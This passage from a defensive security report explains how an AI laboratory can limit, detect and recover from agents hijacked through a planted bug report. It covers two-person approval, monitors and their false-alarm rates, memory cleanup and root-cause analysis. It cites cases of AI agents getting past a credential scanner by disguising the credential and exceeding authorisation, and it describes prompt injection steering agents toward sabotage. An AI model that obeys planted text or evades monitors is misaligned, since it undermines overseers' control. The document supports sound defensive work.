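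Several methods reduce the number of approval requests while keeping people in control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which a person approves a whole plan once, and others that interrupt the person only when an agent tries to leave its sandbox. Approving a plan helps only if software then holds the agent to it. Otherwise, an agent could get a sensible plan approved, then read a planted report and do something else.

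Rules that people set in advance also have drawbacks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research showing that a permission may not suit a later situation. For example, the laboratory could reasonably let agents restart small test jobs without asking, but the same permission might be a mistake in the last week of a major run. Permissions should therefore specify the kind of job as well as the action.

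In the laboratory, only a few actions need two people:

- changing the training settings or data of a major run;
- giving an agent access that it normally lacks;
- altering the gate's rules;
- deleting logs or the saved states from which a run could restart.

One engineer's approval is enough for a configuration change to a small experiment. Agents can carry out restarts, moves between machines and other standard repairs without approval, within limits on how often they may repeat them.

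Refusing an agent permission needs as much thought as granting it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a person denies permission. This often helps, but it can undermine the refusal if the person objected to the result and not just the method. An engineer who rejects a new learning rate should therefore be able to block that change for the whole job, whichever tool the agent tries next.

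### What the approver should see

The first engineer to review a change may get most of their information from the investigator's explanation. If the investigator has been hijacked, that explanation is partly the outsider's work. The investigator might write, in good technical English, that the software's maintainers recommend the new value, and cite the planted report as evidence. A second engineer who reads the same explanation could be deceived in the same way, so two people can also have a common-cause failure.

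Engineers need more context than Anthropic's automated reviewer receives, but an ordinary program can supply much of it. For each change to a major run, the approval screen should show:

- the old and new values, which the program takes directly from the two files;
- the runs that the change would affect, and how much work they have already done;
- the source of each new value, including the author and date of any outside document;
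- whether the laboratory could reverse the change, and how much training it would lose by doing so.

The agent's explanation should be on a separate page, labeled with its author. The second engineer should record a provisional decision before opening that page, and look for the reason in the laboratory's own test results or the software's official documentation. If the only support for a new setting is a report from an unknown account, the engineers should test the setting on a small copy of the job before approving it. A successful test lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because some faults appear only at full scale.

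Approvers need to see the exact values because a harmful change may be tiny. The description "adjusted the learning rate to improve stability" gives them almost nothing to judge. If they can see that the rate would fall by 30%, five weeks into a run that has shown no instability, they have good reason to ask questions.

### Assigning the duties in the laboratory

The table shows how duties are divided for one configuration change to a major run. Each row assigns a duty to a different party and prohibits the combination of duties that would let that party complete the change alone.

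| Duty | Who performs it | What that party can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the fault and recommend a repair | Investigator agent | Edit files or contact a configuration editor |
| Decide that a change is needed and request it | Engineer on duty | Give the second approval |
| Prepare the new file | Configuration editor agent | Read outside text or apply the change |
| Check the file against fixed rules | Policy gate | Change its own rules |
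| Approve the exact file | Second engineer | Edit the file after approving it |
| Apply the change once | Executor program | Accept a file whose fingerprint has changed |
| Maintain the gate's rules | Security team, with the cluster team's agreement | Change the rules alone |
| Review the records | Staff who don't manage access | Alter or delete the records |

If the outsider's bug report persuades an investigator, the investigator can only recommend a change. The engineer on duty might accept the recommendation and type the request. The configuration editor then prepares the file without seeing the report, and the gate rejects any value outside the approved range. A value inside the range goes to the second engineer, who has to find support for it that doesn't depend on the report. The outsider now has to mislead both engineers with a value that seems plausible but still does enough harm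 to be worthwhile.

A program should choose the second engineer at random from those qualified, as Clark and Wilson suggested. This makes it harder for a spy on the staff to pick a sympathetic approver. Rotating the agents in the same way would achieve little, because every copy of a model is likely to accept the same argument. If the laboratory does add an automated reviewer, it should use a different developer's model, show it only the request and the file, and let it refuse changes but never approve them. A hijacked reviewer could then delay changes, but it couldn't replace an engineer's decision.

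The extra work is manageable if the laboratory requires a second review only for changes that affect major runs. Suppose five of the 30 daily configuration repairs in the earlier example affect such a run. A second ten-minute review of each would add 50 minutes a day, while reviewing all 30 again would add five hours. The laboratory can check whether second engineers review changes carefully by occasionally submitting one that is harmless but clearly wrong. If the engineers approve most of these, they need fewer requests or better information.

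NIST advises organisations to consider the danger of requiring two people to approve an action when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. A failing training run is rarely that urgent, but a delay can still be expensive. The laboratory can let any engineer on duty pause a run alone, because a pause delays the run without altering what the model learns. One person should also be enough to restart it with the same settings. Restarting with different settings should require two people, even at night, because an attacker who can cause a failure can time it for when few people are working.

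## Detecting a hijacked agent and responding

Limits and approvals make sabotage harder, but the laboratory may overlook a writable folder, or two engineers may approve a bad value that looks plausible. So the laboratory also needs to detect a hijacking that gets through and repair the damage. Insider-risk teams already do both when the insider is a person, using methods that depend on how people behave.

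### How organisations detect human insiders

Behavioural analytics software builds a baseline of each employee's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as an accountant opening chip designs. Data-loss tools check for sensitive files leaving by email, upload or portable drive. Colleagues can report things that no software records, such as a grievance or unexplained wealth.

Some of the best public evidence on behavioural analytics comes from *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system Google has used since 2018. One neural network summarises an employee's role, team and meetings. Others summarise who usually opens a particular document, database table or internal website. The system then measures how far apart the two summaries are, so opening a file gets a low score if the employee's close colleagues use it and a high score if only distant teams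 do.

Google tested Facade by adding the activity of 15 simulated attackers to the real activity of more than 100,000 employees. When analysts could investigate only ten people a day, Facade led them to three or four of the attackers, which is impressive for so little work but leaves most of them undetected. The result also depends on the assumption that analysts would recognise any attacker they investigated. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect a harmful act that looks like the employee's everyday work.

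Other results are weaker. *ADSAGE* (2020) cites a detector that caught 86% of threats in a widely used artificial dataset but wrongly flagged 20% of harmless activity, which would mean 200,000 false alarms per million records. Using a language model doesn't guarantee better results. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), two models that screened simulated staff had the same headline accuracy score but false-positive rates of 2% and 81%.

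Data-loss tools would not detect sabotage if no data leaves the organization. It is hard to measure how well reports from colleagues catch insiders, because an employer can't count the insiders nobody reported.

### Which signals disappear and which appear

Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade does not apply to AI agents because it relies on meetings, code reviews and reporting lines. Other familiar signs of a human insider threat are also missing. An operations agent has no debts, stress or motive for an investigator to discover, and activity at 3 a.m. is not unusual because it works then every night.

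One of Facade's filters could hide a hijacking. It discards an unusual event if several people in similar jobs did something similar at about the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason. The filter is safe only if compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. A single bug report could redirect 20 copies of the operations agent, and the filter would discard their matching behaviour. The laboratory should instead treat a sudden change in behaviour shared by several agents as a warning.

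The laboratory gets logs of everything each agent read and requested, which it can compare with the agent's written task. If an engineer asked an agent to restart a failed job, a detector can flag the agent for opening another project's files.

These records can still have gaps, because a program that an agent starts may change files without any further request from the model. The laboratory therefore needs the operating system's records as well. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and using several independent monitors to compare agents' reports with system records.

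An agent's written reasoning can also provide clues, but it may be getting less useful. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use that model's reasoning. Upgrading the operations agents could therefore weaken a detector that worked on the previous model.

### Evidence on behavioural analytics for agents

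There is little evidence about commercial products beyond the vendors' claims. Exabeam's *Modernizing the CERT Insider Threat Framework for the Agentic Enterprise* promotes a product category called Agent Behavior Analytics but gives no accuracy figures. Its example is an assistant that gradually starts accessing other departments' records over several weeks. But a hijacking can begin and end within one session, leaving no gradual change to detect.

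*AI Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Huntress, likewise recommends baselines without measuring how well they work. Huntress also describes a case in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to troubleshoot a computer that criminals had already compromised. Codex's legitimate commands looked enough like an attacker's to set off alerts, which analysts then had to sort by hand.

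Academic researchers have published measurements of detectors, mostly under unrealistic conditions. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, a far higher share than they would in a real organisation.

They then tested several detectors themselves. One gave a hijacked session a higher score than a normal session 88% of the time. Yet if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for each true one. Its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% when it no longer recognised any of the agents' tools. Changing one property of the planted text, which an attacker controls, cut the share of attacks it caught from 77% to 3%. None of the detectors trained on one set of tasks did better than chance on another.

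AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, performed better on new tasks. It is a language model that compares an agent's actions with the user's request. It isn't given the tools' output, so text planted there doesn't reach it directly. On one set of tasks, it caught 90% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 17% of normal ones. When Abbasi and colleagues ran it on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% and wrongly flagged 4%. On the other set, the Claude version wrongly flagged 31% of normal sessions. The laboratory would have to test such a monitor on its own agents' work before trusting its alarms.

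An AI laboratory that runs its own model may be able to detect attacks using the model's internals, which most companies cannot access. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites one such detector, MindGuard, which uses the model's internal attention patterns and reached 94% to 99% average precision at finding tampered tools. This result may not carry over to planted bug reports.

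### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the laboratory's 200 agents take 100,000 actions a day, and an outsider is directing 10 of them. A detector catches 90% of the hijacked actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. At 15 minutes each, checking them all would take about 252 hours a day. The analysts would soon start ignoring alarms, including the nine real ones.

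The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm without considering how rare attacks are. It has been a problem in computer security for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that false-alarm rates fell only about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while data volume grew much more.

For at least half of its alarms to be real, the laboratory's detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%. Lowering a detector's false-alarm rate usually makes it miss more attacks. Facade can operate at about 0.009%, but it then finds only about a tenth of the attack events aimed at one of its four simulated targets.

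The laboratory can do better by examining only high-impact actions, such as changing an agent's access or writing to a folder that training jobs read. Suppose there are 1,000 of these a day, including eight of the 10 hijacked actions. The table assumes that the detector still catches 90% of the hijacked actions it examines.

| Actions examined | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
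|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 high-impact actions | 1% | 7.2 | 9.9 | 42% |
| 1,000 high-impact actions | 3% | 7.2 | 29.8 | 19% |

The last row accounts for the possibility that legitimate high-impact actions may look more like attacks. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 39% of the harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. Even at the higher rate, the laboratory would have about 37 alarms a day, which analysts could check in a little over nine hours. The laboratory could also hold each flagged action until someone had looked at it.

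This approach ignores two of the hijacked actions. One might be an agent saving the outsider's instruction in its notes, which does no harm until another agent reads them. The laboratory should therefore keep records of all 100,000 actions, so investigators can search them once a high-impact alarm proves real.

Grouping alarms also saves work. Facade groups events by employee, but the laboratory should group them by document too. If 14 agents act oddly after opening the same bug report, analysts then have one case to investigate and much stronger evidence than any single alarm would give them.

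### What to do after a hijacking

Suppose analysts investigate an alarm and find that an operations agent has altered a file in a folder the laboratory forgot to protect. A training job has been reading that file for nine days. The table compares the response to the agent with the response to an engineer suspected of the same act.

| Step | Hijacked agent | Engineer suspected of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
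| 1. Stop the harm | Pause the agent, revoke its credentials and freeze its queued jobs | Consult HR and lawyers before suspending the engineer, or keep watching to identify a recruiter |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Save the model's full context, its memory and the exact bug report | Secure the engineer's laptop and messages, then hold an interview |
| 3. Find others | Search for every copy that read the report or a note based on it | Trace the engineer's contacts to find accomplices |
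| 4. Remove the influence | Clear or roll back contaminated memory | Sanction or dismiss the engineer, whose loyalties no one can reset |
| 5. Review earlier output | Check everything the affected agents did after reading the text | Establish the motive and when it arose, then check work since that date |
| 6. Restore | Return files, agents and the training run to states saved before the hijacking | Restore the files and run, then reassign the engineer's work |

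Responders should pause the agent and keep its context intact, because shutting it down could erase the text that explains its behaviour. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, also advises blocking outgoing connections. Investigators should keep their own copy of the bug report, since its author can edit or delete the original. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds cryptographic fingerprints of the model and its instructions, tools and memory, so that investigators can later check whether anyone has changed these components.

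The saved report remains dangerous to any AI tool used in the investigation. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) warns that evidence can mislead such a tool through false statements as well as instructions, and that current defences largely miss the false statements. The danger varies. In one test the paper cites, planted claims that code had passed an audit did not significantly change eight models' verdicts. The laboratory can still use AI to search its logs, but that AI should have no access to live systems, and a person should check its conclusions against the original records.

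The laboratory should remove the report from its internal store before searching for other affected agents, so that no more agents open it. If 14 agents read the report, two of them saved notes about it, and nine others read those notes, the laboratory has 23 agents to pause. Searching only for the report's file name would miss the nine that read the notes.

Clearing memory is difficult if nobody recorded where each note came from. *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 harmful entries in an agent's memory and compared ways to remove them. It scored each method from 0 to 1, with 0 for either doing nothing or wiping everything. Scanning for suspicious content scored only 0.036. Source records and rollback worked better, but memorywire is itself a system that keeps source records, so its developers had an interest in that result. No automatic method could remove a harmful instruction from inside a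 useful note without destroying the note, so a person would have to review a repair note that mixed a real fix with the outsider's setting.

A first clean-up can easily leave damage behind. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without authorisation. After 18 hours, an oversight agent had removed the main package, but 107 unwanted folders and a damaged registry file remained. A full review found them three days after the incident. The laboratory should compare the whole system with a trusted earlier copy, not just check the changes it already knows about.

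*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between blocking an event, repairing what it altered, and repairing everything derived from what it altered. Correcting the altered file in the laboratory would do only the second. The model has been learning under the wrong settings for nine days, so the laboratory should restart training from the last state saved before the change and withdraw any test results or smaller models that came from the affected run. Losing nine days of training is expensive, and managers may prefer to continue if tests find no damage, but those tests could miss the flaw the outsider wanted to introduce.

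Restored agents could pick up the instruction again from copies that the laboratory has not cleaned. The compositional threat analysis therefore recommends preventing them from synchronising with those copies and keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration. Before the agents resume work, the laboratory should add the planted report to its hijacking tests, as *SoK* recommends for incidents generally.

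Much of this advice has had little testing. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents and defences against them, classified only 2 of 452 safeguards in the research literature as recovery measures. The laboratory should rehearse the whole response on a spare system, including restarting a training run.

### Telling a hijacking from other causes

The quickest check is whether the model requested the change. If the file was altered with the agent's key but the scaffolding recorded no matching request, someone may have stolen the key, or a program the agent started may have made the change. If there was a request, investigators should read the task. An engineer who explicitly asked for an unauthorised change has misused the agent. Otherwise, the cause could be something the agent read, a habit from training, or an ordinary mistake.

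*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work. The software starts with the suspicious action and finds the user request that led to it. It marks the steps that went beyond the request and traces them to their origin. If they came from outside content, it classifies the case as prompt injection. Otherwise, the agent may have misunderstood the task or made an error.

AgentTracer found the exact point where the planted text entered in 94% of 600 test attacks, which were hidden among 9,000 normal tool calls. In a smaller comparison, a general-purpose agent working directly from the logs found it 70% of the time. But in the tests, AgentTracer started from a known harmful action, which a real investigator would first have to find. It also relies on the hijacked agent's written reasoning, which it uses to build a map of decisions. Without that map, its accuracy fell from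 91% to 74%.

An agent that misbehaves after reading outside content has not necessarily been attacked. The agent in *Ambient Persuasion* exceeded its authority after reading routine, non-hostile material. Agents also stray without such prompting. Yao and colleagues examined 394 steps from sessions with no planted instructions and found that 25 had genuinely departed from the user's request.

The laboratory can test a suspected passage by replaying the task on isolated copies of the agent. Half should receive the original bug report and half the same report with only the passage removed, so that every copy still has the description of the fault. If 12 of 20 copies make the harmful change with the passage and none of 20 do so without it, the passage almost certainly contributed. Investigators would still have to judge whether its writer intended that effect, and whether the passage gave an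 instruction or triggered a backdoor.

If copies make the change about equally often in both groups, a trained habit is more likely. If no copies make it in either group, the result is inconclusive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that a replay may not reproduce a model's behaviour because of randomness and differences in the reconstructed environment.

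OpenAI also gives an example of misalignment. When a scanner blocked one of its models from using a credential, the model disguised the credential and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner. Repeated efforts to get around controls suggest misalignment rather than an error such as a single wrong number. Some cases are ambiguous. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gives an example of goal misalignment in which an AI assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user. An unclear request could produce the same result.

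The cause determines the remedy, as the table shows.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Main remedy | Who is accountable in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | The change depends on a passage that an outsider wrote | Remove the text, close its route in, and reduce what agents can do after reading it | The head of security |
| Misalignment | Similar behaviour across tasks, with no such passage | Pause every copy, then retrain or replace the model | The head of security, with the developer answerable for the model |
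| Misuse by a user | The user's request asks for the change | Discipline the user and check requesters' permissions | The user, and whoever approved the permissions |
| Ordinary error | An isolated mistake with no effort to avoid controls | Correct it, clarify the instructions and add a check | The engineer named for that group of agents |

OpenAI paused access to its misaligned model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, improved the model's training and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. If the laboratory took the same steps after a hijacking but left the bug report containing the malicious instructions in its store, the next agent to read the report might still obey them.

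### Who is accountable

ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to name an owner for the risk and define legal accountability for agents. The laboratory should do both before it deploys the agents, because scattered logs make responsibility hard to establish afterwards.

Penalties have no effect on an agent, and a formal correction may not either. In the *Ambient Persuasion* case, the agent received a formal correction as part of the clean-up and acknowledged the new policy, but only further testing could show whether it will follow that policy.

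The outsider is to blame for the attack but may never be identified. In the laboratory, the head of security is accountable for letting agents that read text from strangers reach a file that could spoil a training run. The engineer who keeps the list of what those agents can change should explain why the folder holding that file was missing from it. An engineer who only assigned an agent a legitimate repair should not be punished, because punishment would make colleagues hesitate to report strange edits. Insider-risk staff should still interview the people who knew the agents' instructions, in case one of them helped the outsider.

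If an outside provider runs the model, it may hold some of the evidence. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists a coordinated investigation as part of the response to the Hugging Face breach, which involved OpenAI's models. The laboratory's contract should require the provider to preserve records and help with an investigation. It should also state who pays for a ruined training run, since the provider could blame the laboratory for giving the agent too much access, while the laboratory could blame the provider for a model that was too easy to hijack.
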